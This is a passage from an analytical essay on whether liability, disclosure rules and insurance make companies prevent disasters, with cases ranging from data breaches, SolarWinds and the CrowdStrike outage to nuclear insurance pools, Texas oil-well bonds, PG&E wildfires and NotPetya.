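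Lawsuits may add to the pressure. Buckman and colleagues followed about 4,600 organisations that had already suffered a breach, and report up to 50 percent fewer further breaches in states where consumers could sue. That figure is not credible, because it compares an estimated fall of 0.054 breaches a year with a baseline of 0.108 taken from the statistical model. The actual average in the data was 0.036, so the estimated fall is larger than the number of breaches there were to prevent. Kesari's 3.4 percent reduction in identity theft is a more believable estimate of the effect of the right to sue, but Vaaler and Greenwood found no effect on breaches.

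Publicity seems to influence what companies do after a breach. Bana and colleagues compared job advertisements before and after breaches became public. Companies became 2 percentage points more likely to advertise for security staff, and the increase was about the same for lawyers and public relations staff. When a breach attracted a lot of news coverage and online searches, hiring shifted towards security. Most breaches attract little attention, so most companies never face this pressure. Advertisements also show only that a company wanted to hire someone, not that it did.

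All of these pressures depend on breaches being common. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had listed more than 9,000 by January 2022, so a manager can estimate what a breach would cost from what happened to similar companies. Managers have no such cases to learn from for a disaster that has never happened.

### Telling investors

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a disclosure rule for listed companies. It required them to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. They also had to describe each year how they manage cyber risks and how their boards oversee this work.

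The materiality test leaves out much of the harm that companies have the least reason to prevent. A vendor whose hacked cameras knock other companies offline may have nothing to report if its own sales and legal costs barely change.

There seems to be no good estimate yet of the SEC rule's effect on companies' security spending. The rule reached nearly all listed companies within a year, so researchers can't compare early and late adopters over a long period, as they did with the state laws. Unlisted companies are a poor comparison because they differ in size and in how much they publish. The easily visible early effects concern paperwork. Several companies used the new form for incidents they had not found to be material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report such incidents under a different heading.

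The SEC also tried to use older laws against a vendor. In 2020, SolarWinds, which sells programs for managing computer networks, discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates. Thousands of customers, including US government agencies, had installed the updates. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, alleging that they had misled investors about how well the company protected its systems.

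The SEC also argued that the legal duty to maintain internal accounting controls covered cybersecurity, which would have let it penalise listed companies for poor security as well as poor disclosure. In July 2024, a federal judge rejected that argument and dismissed most of the other claims. The main surviving claim concerned a statement about security practices on SolarWinds's website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 without obtaining a penalty, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

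## Does liability make software and other products safer?

A company that loses money because of a software flaw seldom recovers much of it from the vendor. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series on whether software makers should pay for insecure products, also suggests that software users are unlikely to recover damages.

Software licences commonly disclaim any promise that the program will work and cap the vendor's liability, often at about what the customer paid. Courts generally enforce these terms in contracts between businesses.

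A victim without a contract can sue in tort, the branch of law that covers accidents between strangers. But tort usually compensates injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses, a limit called the economic loss rule. If a flaw in a factory's control software starts a fire, the owner can sue for the damage to the building, but if the same flaw only stops production for a week, the owner generally has to rely on the contract. The websites that lost sales when Mirai knocked Dyn offline had no damaged property and no contract with the camera makers.

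Causation is also hard to prove. Someone whose medical records were stolen has to show that this theft, and not another, led to the fraud on their account. The vendor can argue that the hospital never installed the patch and that a criminal did the damage.

A court would also have to decide how many flaws are too many, since all large programs have some. Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) describes a proposal by the lawyer Jim Dempsey to sort flaws into three groups: easy ones that the vendor should have found, hard ones that it could not reasonably have found, and those in between, which the lawsuits would be about.

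The debate over software liability goes back to at least 1980, according to a history by Woods. In March 2023, the White House proposed a law that would make vendors liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but no such law had been enacted when the administration left office in 2025. Because vendors have rarely had to pay, there is little direct evidence of how liability would affect software.

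### Security orders from the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the longest record of legal action against device makers. It can sue companies whose security is deceptive or unfair to consumers, but it generally can't fine them for a first offence. Instead it obtains an order, and a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. An order is therefore more like a mandate for a single company than like damages.

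| Company | The problem | What the order required |
|---|---|---|
| TRENDnet (2013) | Hackers posted live video from nearly 700 home cameras | A security programme, outside assessments every two years for 20 years, and two years of free help for customers |
| ASUS (2016) | Hackers reached more than 12,900 storage devices attached to its routers | A security programme, assessments for 20 years, and clear notice of updates |
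| D-Link (2019) | The FTC alleged that routers and cameras had well-known flaws | Security tests before release, automatic updates, a way for researchers to report flaws, and assessments for 10 years |

None of the three paid a penalty. The D-Link case also shows how hard harm is to prove, even for a government. In 2017, a judge dismissed the FTC's claim that the company's security was unfair, because the agency had not identified a single consumer whose data had been exposed. The judge let most of the claims that D-Link had misled its customers proceed, and the company settled.

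The orders have become more specific. In 2018, an appeals court threw out an order against a medical laboratory because its requirement of "reasonable" security was too vague to enforce. The D-Link order in 2019 listed particular engineering steps.

We know what these companies had to change but not how much safer their devices became. The assessors report to the FTC, which doesn't routinely publish the results, and no study seems to have compared the companies' products with their competitors' before and after these changes. The companies also hire the assessors themselves, as Gujarat's polluting plants did, although the FTC can reject D-Link's choice.

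### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

Delta Air Lines was the US airline worst affected by the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. It cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *One year after travel meltdown Delta CrowdStrike dispute far from over* (2025). Gizmodo reported that Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court that October.

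CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day and pointed to a clause in its contract with Delta (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CrowdStrike strikes back against Delta with a lawsuit of its own* (2024)). CrowdStrike's lawyer said Delta could recover at most single-digit millions of dollars, less than a fiftieth of the claimed loss. The company also argued that Georgia's economic loss rule barred the tort claims.

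In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Courts often refuse to apply a contractual cap on damages to gross negligence. Delta says a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. But the judge dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices (Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). A year after the outage, the case was still pending.

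CrowdStrike changed its engineering long before any court could rule. Within three weeks it had promised to release such updates in stages, let customers control when they received them, add checks to the program and hire outside reviewers. Microsoft later required gradual releases from all security vendors in its partner programme, a private mandate that also covered CrowdStrike's competitors.

Fear of losing customers probably influenced these changes more than liability did. CrowdStrike had annual revenue of about $3 billion, so losing 1 percent of its business would have cost it $30 million a year, several times what it said it could owe Delta. Its shares fell by about a third in two weeks. It gave customers extra products and flexible terms, and kept about 97 percent of its subscription revenue. The threat of a lawsuit may still have mattered, because CrowdStrike could not be sure that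 a court would enforce the cap on its liability. Even a 10 percent chance of paying the full $500 million Delta claimed is an expected loss of $50 million.

Before the outage, neither pressure had been enough to make CrowdStrike release its smaller updates in stages, although this was a well-known precaution that it already took with larger updates to its program. It began doing so only after the disaster had made the risk obvious. The outage also hurt CrowdStrike's own customers, who knew it was to blame. A vendor whose product harms strangers would have felt much less commercial pressure.

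Customers' insurers paid some of the losses too. United is suing one insurer for a $5 million share of its claim and says its other insurers all paid their shares (Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026)). Such insurance helps the victim but gives the vendor no reason to take care unless the insurer recovers the money from the vendor.

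### When would vendor liability help?

Customers also influence how bad an outage gets, and making CrowdStrike pay for all the damage could give them less reason to prepare. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it had refused offers of help. Delta disputes that it was at fault but says it has since made significant changes to its systems. It might have had less reason to make them if it had expected full compensation.

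August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, users decide whether to buy a program and whether to install its patches. Patching takes effort, and users who don't bother put other users at risk. The results depend on how often attackers strike before a patch exists, which is called a zero-day attack. When the vendor can invest in security, the model gives these results:

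| Policy | Zero-day attacks unlikely | Zero-day attacks likely |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for users' losses | Can raise both security investment and social welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays users' patching costs | Full payment can be best | Partial payment helps if patching is cheap |
| Government sets a security standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Worse than partial payment if patching is fairly cheap |

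Liability for losses does poorly partly because the vendor can reduce what it owes without improving security, by raising the price so that fewer people use the program. A shorter account, August's *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, advises governments not to impose this kind of liability where users' risks depend on one another, even though the vendor sometimes invests more under it.

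The figures in CISA's 2021 directive imply that attackers were using less than 2 percent of known flaws by the day of disclosure, so zero-day attacks seem unlikely for a typical flaw. Under the model, this makes a standard look attractive. But AI may be raising that share, and the model has not been checked against vendors' behaviour. It also covers only losses among a program's users, so it can't be used to predict the effects of liability to outsiders.

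### Europe's new rules

The European Union will soon remove some obstacles to suing vendors. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

Liability under the directive is strict, and a vendor can't exclude or cap it in a licence. A vendor can be liable for a missing security update or for a flaw that a criminal exploits. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely. The court can also order the vendor to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the vendor refuses. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a vendor that builds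 it into a product is liable for defects in that product.

The directive largely keeps the economic loss rule. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for business, and the loss of personal data files. Delta could not use the directive to sue CrowdStrike. The shops that Mirai took offline could not claim under it either, and neither could a person whose only complaint is that a hacker read their messages. The directive would matter far more if a hacked heating system started fires or an AI system gave advice that injured people.

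Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't sue a company under the directive itself. They have to rely on older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive where they can.

No product has yet been sold under the new rules, so their effect on safety is unknown. Galasso and Luo (2024) note in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that, before the EU adopted the rules, business groups mainly objected that they would harm innovation and competitiveness. There seems to be no systematic evidence that vendors are redesigning products in preparation. If vendors do improve their security over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether the new rules were the cause, because the main duties of the Cyber Resilience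 Act take effect only a year after they do.

### Small aircraft: what happened when liability ended

Other industries have a longer record with liability than software does. By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft could be sued over any plane they had ever built, including some from the 1930s that were still flying. Piper had gone bankrupt and Cessna had stopped making small planes. In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, and Cessna resumed production.

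*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age limit to test how liability affects safety. It compared planes on either side of the limit, before and after the law, allowing for age, model and year of construction. Accidents fell by 13.6 percent when liability ended, according to Tabarrok's summary of the published study in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

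In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Helland and Tabarrok put the reduction at about 11 percent, from a base of 0.74 percent of planes having an accident each year. They found almost the same reduction among planes that turned 18 after the law passed. When they pretended that Congress had acted in 1987, the effect disappeared, which makes it less likely that planes become safer at 18 for some other reason.

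Safety seems to have improved because owners and pilots became more careful when they could no longer sue. They retired some old planes, flew much less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Much of the improvement came from flying less, so the risk per hour of flight probably fell by less than 13.6 percent.

The study was set up to isolate how users respond to liability, so it can't show that liability makes products more dangerous. The manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, and new planes still came with 18 years of liability. A liability law for software would be meant to influence how manufacturers respond, which the study leaves out.

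Liability can also reduce safety by making new products expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new planes by 90 percent and, because the fleet aged as a result, raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent. Fuel prices and recessions probably explain some of the fall in sales. Still, a security rule or liability law that makes new routers much more expensive could similarly keep old, unpatched ones in use.

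### Medical implants: when the supplier leaves

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its products began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the business. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

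DuPont and other large suppliers stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) measured the effect of this withdrawal on new inventions by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers were facing lawsuits of their own.

In the 2019 version of the study, Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign implant makers, who had easier access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the decline was due at least partly to the shortage of materials, and not just to patients' loss of confidence in implants. Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability in 1998, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

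The study estimates that the missing devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from safer ones. Its main lesson is that it matters who is liable. DuPont didn't design the implants and had almost nothing to gain from them, so lawsuits gave it a reason to leave the market, but it could do little to make the implants safer. Many software products also depend on components whose makers earn little or nothing from each use, which is a good argument for the EU's open-source exemption.

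### Evidence that manufacturers respond

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Those with higher liability costs, as measured by their insurance, spent more on research. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent. At very high levels, it led manufacturers to introduce fewer new products.

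The extra research mostly concerned products rather than manufacturing processes, as we would expect if firms were trying to avoid lawsuits over unsafe designs. But the study compared different firms at roughly the same time. A company that develops unusual products may have both a large research budget and high insurance premiums, without one causing the other. More research spending also doesn't necessarily mean safer products.

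More recent studies of medical devices measure safety more directly. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, which lasted seven years on average, a company was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the kind in dispute. It also filed more safety-related patents, and deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the reported problems with devices it introduced during or after the lawsuit. Galasso and Luo didn't know how many people used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk to patients.

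The same study found that disclosure makes lawsuits more likely. For about twenty years, the FDA let makers of some devices report problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Companies with more public reports faced more lawsuits, but additional hidden reports made no difference to the number of lawsuits. In Shavell's terms, publishing the reports raised q, the chance that victims sue.

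*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) offers the best evidence that liability can make manufacturers take more care. When the FDA moved some moderate-risk devices into its lowest risk class, their makers no longer needed approval before sale, but they also could no longer defend themselves in court by saying that the FDA had cleared the product. Yearly hospitalisations linked to the deregulated devices fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to similar devices.

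The effect is surprisingly large. Most of the counts are not adjusted for how often doctors used the devices, but a smaller sample with this adjustment gave similar results. Two further findings make liability a plausible explanation. The gains were concentrated among large firms, which have more to lose in court than small ones that can go bankrupt. And when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose makers had already lost the legal defence, safety didn't improve.

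These were established, fairly low-risk products, and Rogers finds that deregulation works better for older types of device. Hospitalisations may have risen for devices that moved from the highest risk class to the middle one, where the legal defence remained. The study is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if liability replaced approval for a new and dangerous technology.

### Is liability worth what it costs?

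Shavell, whose model explains when liability fails, later became more sceptical of it for other reasons. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2009, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability adds little for many products, because companies already lose sales if their products hurt customers and regulators already require many precautions. They also estimate that it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses to get a dollar to a victim, so getting $100 million to victims costs over $200 million in total.

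*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010), a reply in the same journal, argues that the evidence falls far short of showing that liability adds nothing to the incentives from markets and regulators, and that the original article ignores other benefits of letting victims sue. Polinsky and Shavell stand by their doubts, especially about widely sold products, in their answer, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010).

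Goldberg and Zipursky are right that the evidence was thin, and the later device studies strengthen their case. But the cost argument is serious, and a legal right to compensation can be worth having even if it prevents few accidents. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since one asks mainly whether liability reduces accidents at a reasonable cost and the other also asks what a company owes the people it injures.

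Polinsky and Shavell's argument is much weaker for products that harm strangers, because the two substitutes for liability, market pressure and regulation, are not working well for them. Buyers have little reason to punish a vendor whose camera is hijacked to attack someone else, and Britain's device rules have so far led to no known fine. Yet these are also the cases where the economic loss rule most often prevents a lawsuit, and the new EU directive leaves that rule in place.

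## What do firms do when a disaster could cost more than they are worth?

Shavell argued that a judgment-proof firm, one that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, has too little incentive to prevent that harm, even where third parties can sue. Economists have tested this on small oil producers, industrial plants and filling stations, which have enough accidents to analyze statistically. The evidence on disasters as large as a reactor meltdown is mostly case histories.

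### Oil producers that had to post a bond

An oil producer in Texas is supposed to plug its wells when they run dry, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Around 2000, two-fifths of the state's producers had revenue under $87,000 a year in 2010 dollars. Many could avoid this cost by going bankrupt and leaving the wells to the state.

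In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay the state if the producer fails to clean up. The insurer bases the bond's price on the producer's ability to pay and its safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, starting in March 2002. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, Boomhower could compare the output of similar firms that became bonded at different times (*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, 2019).

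In the year the rule took effect, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7 percent. The total number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by almost a quarter, with most of the improvement among small firms.

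Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, are the closest thing in the data to a disaster. Boomhower found that they fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51 percent compared with the trend in neighbouring Louisiana. The second estimate is a fairer test but very imprecise, because the margin of error includes falls from roughly 5 to 97 percent.

The bonds were small, at $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells and $250,000 for one with 100 or more. Plugging 100 wells would typically cost at least $2 million. The rule probably worked more by making each producer persuade an insurer to back it than by setting money aside. Producers that could not get backing at an affordable price had to leave, and larger firms with better records took over most of their production.

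The rule did not solve the problem for good. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). One reason may be that a company can sell an old well to a weaker one before the cleanup falls due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and those that went to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged. Small firms can also run old wells more cheaply, so not every sale is meant to avoid cleanup costs.

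### A ruling that protected parent companies

A company can also limit its potential losses by putting a dangerous plant into a subsidiary. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average of $43 million for the worst ones, but a subsidiary may not have that much. Until 1998, appeals courts in different parts of the country disagreed about when the parent company had to pay the rest. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to do so. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly runs the polluting facility.

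The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some regions and changed little in others. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to compare plants owned by 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, plants in the newly protected regions released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than comparable plants elsewhere. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution.

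Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from weaker precautions. The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, which is good evidence for Shavell's theory because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. The increase was modest, perhaps because other environmental laws still applied. But it was an increase in routine dumping, which a company can see and measure, and the same ruling may have weakened precautions against rarer accidents that pollution databases don't record.

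### Fuel tanks: when private insurers replaced a state fund

Many filling stations could not afford to clean up a serious leak from their underground tanks. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage per leak. Private insurance was scarce, so many states created cleanup funds, financed mostly by fuel taxes. An owner typically paid the fund $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting.

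Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states:

| Yearly leaks per 100 sites | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
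| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. They assume that, without the change, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. Michigan started from a higher rate, so it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. On that assumption, the change still prevented about 2,000 leaks and saved about $250 million.

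Insurers charged according to risk. One quoted $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and up to $1,850 for an old single-walled one. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more to buy but saved over $5,300 in premiums over its life. Another insurer refused to cover systems from the 1970s that had no protection against corrosion. In Illinois, the number of active stations dropped abruptly at the end of 1998, when a federal deadline for upgrading old tanks passed. Michigan had no such drop, apparently because station owners there had already upgraded or closed their old tanks.

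Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms can escape fines through bankruptcy and often ignore safety mandates. Michigan still relied on a mandate, but it required firms to carry insurance, and checking for a valid policy is easier than inspecting every tank.

Fuel tanks are unusually easy to insure. An insurer can find out a tank's age and material and can learn from thousands of leaks a year which tanks fail, and the average cleanup in the study cost $125,000. An insurer asked to cover a nuclear accident has none of these advantages.

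### Nuclear power: a cap, a shared bill and peer inspection

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it believed that utilities and reactor suppliers would not build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out who would pay if a large reactor harmed the public today:

1. The plant's own insurer pays the first $500 million.
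2. The owners of all 95 covered reactors share the next $15 billion equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. If that is not enough, each owner pays a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress decides whether anyone pays for the rest.

Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying the full amount would take about seven years. After a severe release, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict.

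The total is large, but the damage from an accident could far exceed it. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion, while the American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. The largest payout so far was about $71 million, after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

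The shared layer gives an owner little reason to improve its own reactor, because the owner pays the same amount wherever the accident happens. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that uses up the whole pool. An owner with one reactor can expect to pay about $17,000 a year towards accidents at its own plant and $1.56 million a year towards accidents at the other 94. Based on these payments alone, it should worry much more about its competitors' safety than its own, though an accident at its own plant would also destroy a very valuable reactor.

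*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) models how the pool would affect the installation of a new safety system. Under the rules of the time, owners shared the bill equally, up to $5 million per reactor, and in the model the owner of an average plant waited 3.8 years to install the system. Raising the maximum to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.6 years, but adding a 30 percent discount for owners with the system cut it to 1.7 years. These results come from assumed costs and accident rates, not observed behaviour, but the logic seems sound. Congress has since raised the maximum to more than thirty times the old $5 million and kept it the same for every reactor.

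After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced plant staff to inspect every plant in the country. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session each year. In 1994 the political scientist Joseph Rees described the operators as "hostages of each other".

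Devanney, a commentator very critical of the official regulator, credits the Price-Anderson pool with creating this system of peer inspection, since it made the operators one another's insurers. That is hard to believe, because in 1979 an operator could owe the pool only $5 million per reactor, while the cleanup at Three Mile Island was expected to cost its owner about $1 billion. Operators probably had more to fear from a public backlash, since another accident anywhere could have led the government to close plants everywhere. Devanney argues more convincingly that operators can't easily leave the scheme, though it is officially voluntary, because a plant that refused peer inspection would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

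It is hard to tell how much safer peer inspection made the plants, because every operator joined and the government tightened its own rules at about the same time. The pool excludes reactors of less than 100 megawatts, so the owners of large reactors would not help pay for an accident at a small one.

### Does the profit motive make a nuclear plant safer?

Starting in the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would compromise safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with the others and found that safety had, if anything, improved. The sold plants had fewer fires and unplanned shutdowns, and their workers received less radiation, even though the plants generated more electricity.

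Hausman suggests that safety improved because a shutdown became more expensive for the owner. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so an owner selling power at market prices lost a lot of profit each day the plant was offline. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers even during a shutdown.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a later study, corrected problems in the data on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller effect. The effect was not statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The most cautious conclusion is that private ownership did not make these plants noticeably less safe. Neither study could measure the risk of a meltdown, and precautions that keep a plant running may do little against an earthquake or a flood.

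Hausman also warns that the result depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because the operator's liability for a catastrophe is limited. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that plants far from the regulator's regional offices tend to get less experienced inspectors. Martucci (2026), in *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*, describes several dozen rule changes under way since May 2025. One proposal would reduce the reporting of non-emergency events and allow more flexible control-room staffing. The regulator says this would not compromise safety, but the reduced reporting could remove some of the information that would reveal a decline in safety.

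### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. For large tankers, the act raised the limit on liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton of the ship's size, and removed the limit if the spill resulted from gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules. Owners also had to prove that they could pay up to the limit. The act required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones between 1995 and 2015.

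Some companies responded by reducing their exposure. Within months of it becoming likely that Congress would pass the law, Shell announced that it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports and rely on other owners' ships. If a rich company hands the work to a poorer one, tougher liability can leave less money than before to pay for damage from each cargo, as with the old wells in Texas. The requirement to prove ability to pay limited this problem but did not remove it, because companies only had to show they could pay the capped amount.

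Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply in the early 1990s, when few tankers had double hulls, so the new hulls can't explain much of that fall. In a 1998 review of the law, the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, attributed part of the fall to owners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, and part to stricter inspections by ports and by the companies that hire tankers. The Exxon Valdez spill would have made some owners more careful under any law. Large spills worldwide had also already fallen, from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine in the 1980s.

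The effect of double hulls is easier to isolate than that of liability, because researchers can compare ships with and without them, while liability applied to every owner at once. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) studied American accidents and estimated that a double hull reduced the average spill by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. The evidence for the mandate is therefore stronger, though the timing suggests that liability and inspections helped somewhat before double hulls came into use.

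### Pacific Gas and Electric: liability without enough prevention

California courts can hold an electric utility strictly liable for property that its equipment burns. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had a lot to lose under this rule, since its shares were worth about $35 billion before the fires of October 2017. In November 2018, a worn hook on one of its transmission towers broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The line was almost a century old, and PG&E had not had anyone climb that tower to inspect it since at least 2001.

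PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires, which it estimated at more than $30 billion. It later settled most of them for $25.5 billion and pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Victims received part of their settlement in PG&E shares, so their compensation depended on the company's future profits.

PG&E spent much more on preventing wildfires after the Camp Fire. In 2016 it had spent roughly $400 million on clearing trees from its lines, about half of it in response to a drought. Its first wildfire plan after the fire budgeted $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for 2019, and its plan for 2023 to 2025 budgeted a total of about $18 billion. The later figures exaggerate the increase because they also include stronger equipment and buried lines. PG&E also began to cut off power to large areas in dangerous winds. It still caused disasters,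 including the Dixie Fire of 2021, which burned almost a million acres.

Limited assets don't explain PG&E's earlier neglect very well, because its shareholders had about as much to lose as the fires eventually cost. The company may have underestimated the danger, and it could hope that regulators would let it pass the cost on to customers. That hope weakened only in late 2017, when California's regulator refused to let San Diego's utility recover $379 million from customers for fires ten years earlier. By then, the San Diego utility had responded to its fires by installing weather stations and cutting power in high winds, but PG&E adopted widespread shutoffs only after a disaster of its own.

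Liability was only one reason for the later spending. A 2018 state law required utilities to submit yearly wildfire plans, and a 2019 law created a compensation fund of about $21 billion, financed by utilities' shareholders and customers. Customers also pay for most of the prevention work through their bills. PG&E's case shows that strict liability can fail to prevent a disaster, but not how much of the change afterwards liability caused.

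### NotPetya and the limits of cyber insurance

The software industry had a disaster of this kind in June 2017. Russian military hackers broke into the small Ukrainian company that made the tax program M.E.Doc and used the program's update system to spread the NotPetya malware. It wiped computers in Ukraine and then at multinational companies with offices there, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Ukrainian police said the vendor had not updated its servers since 2013.

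The vendor had almost no assets that a court judgment could reach, and the people who suffered most did not choose its security measures. The victims' insurers paid part of the cost.

Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in May 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. By then insurers had begun to write clearer exclusions. Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet.

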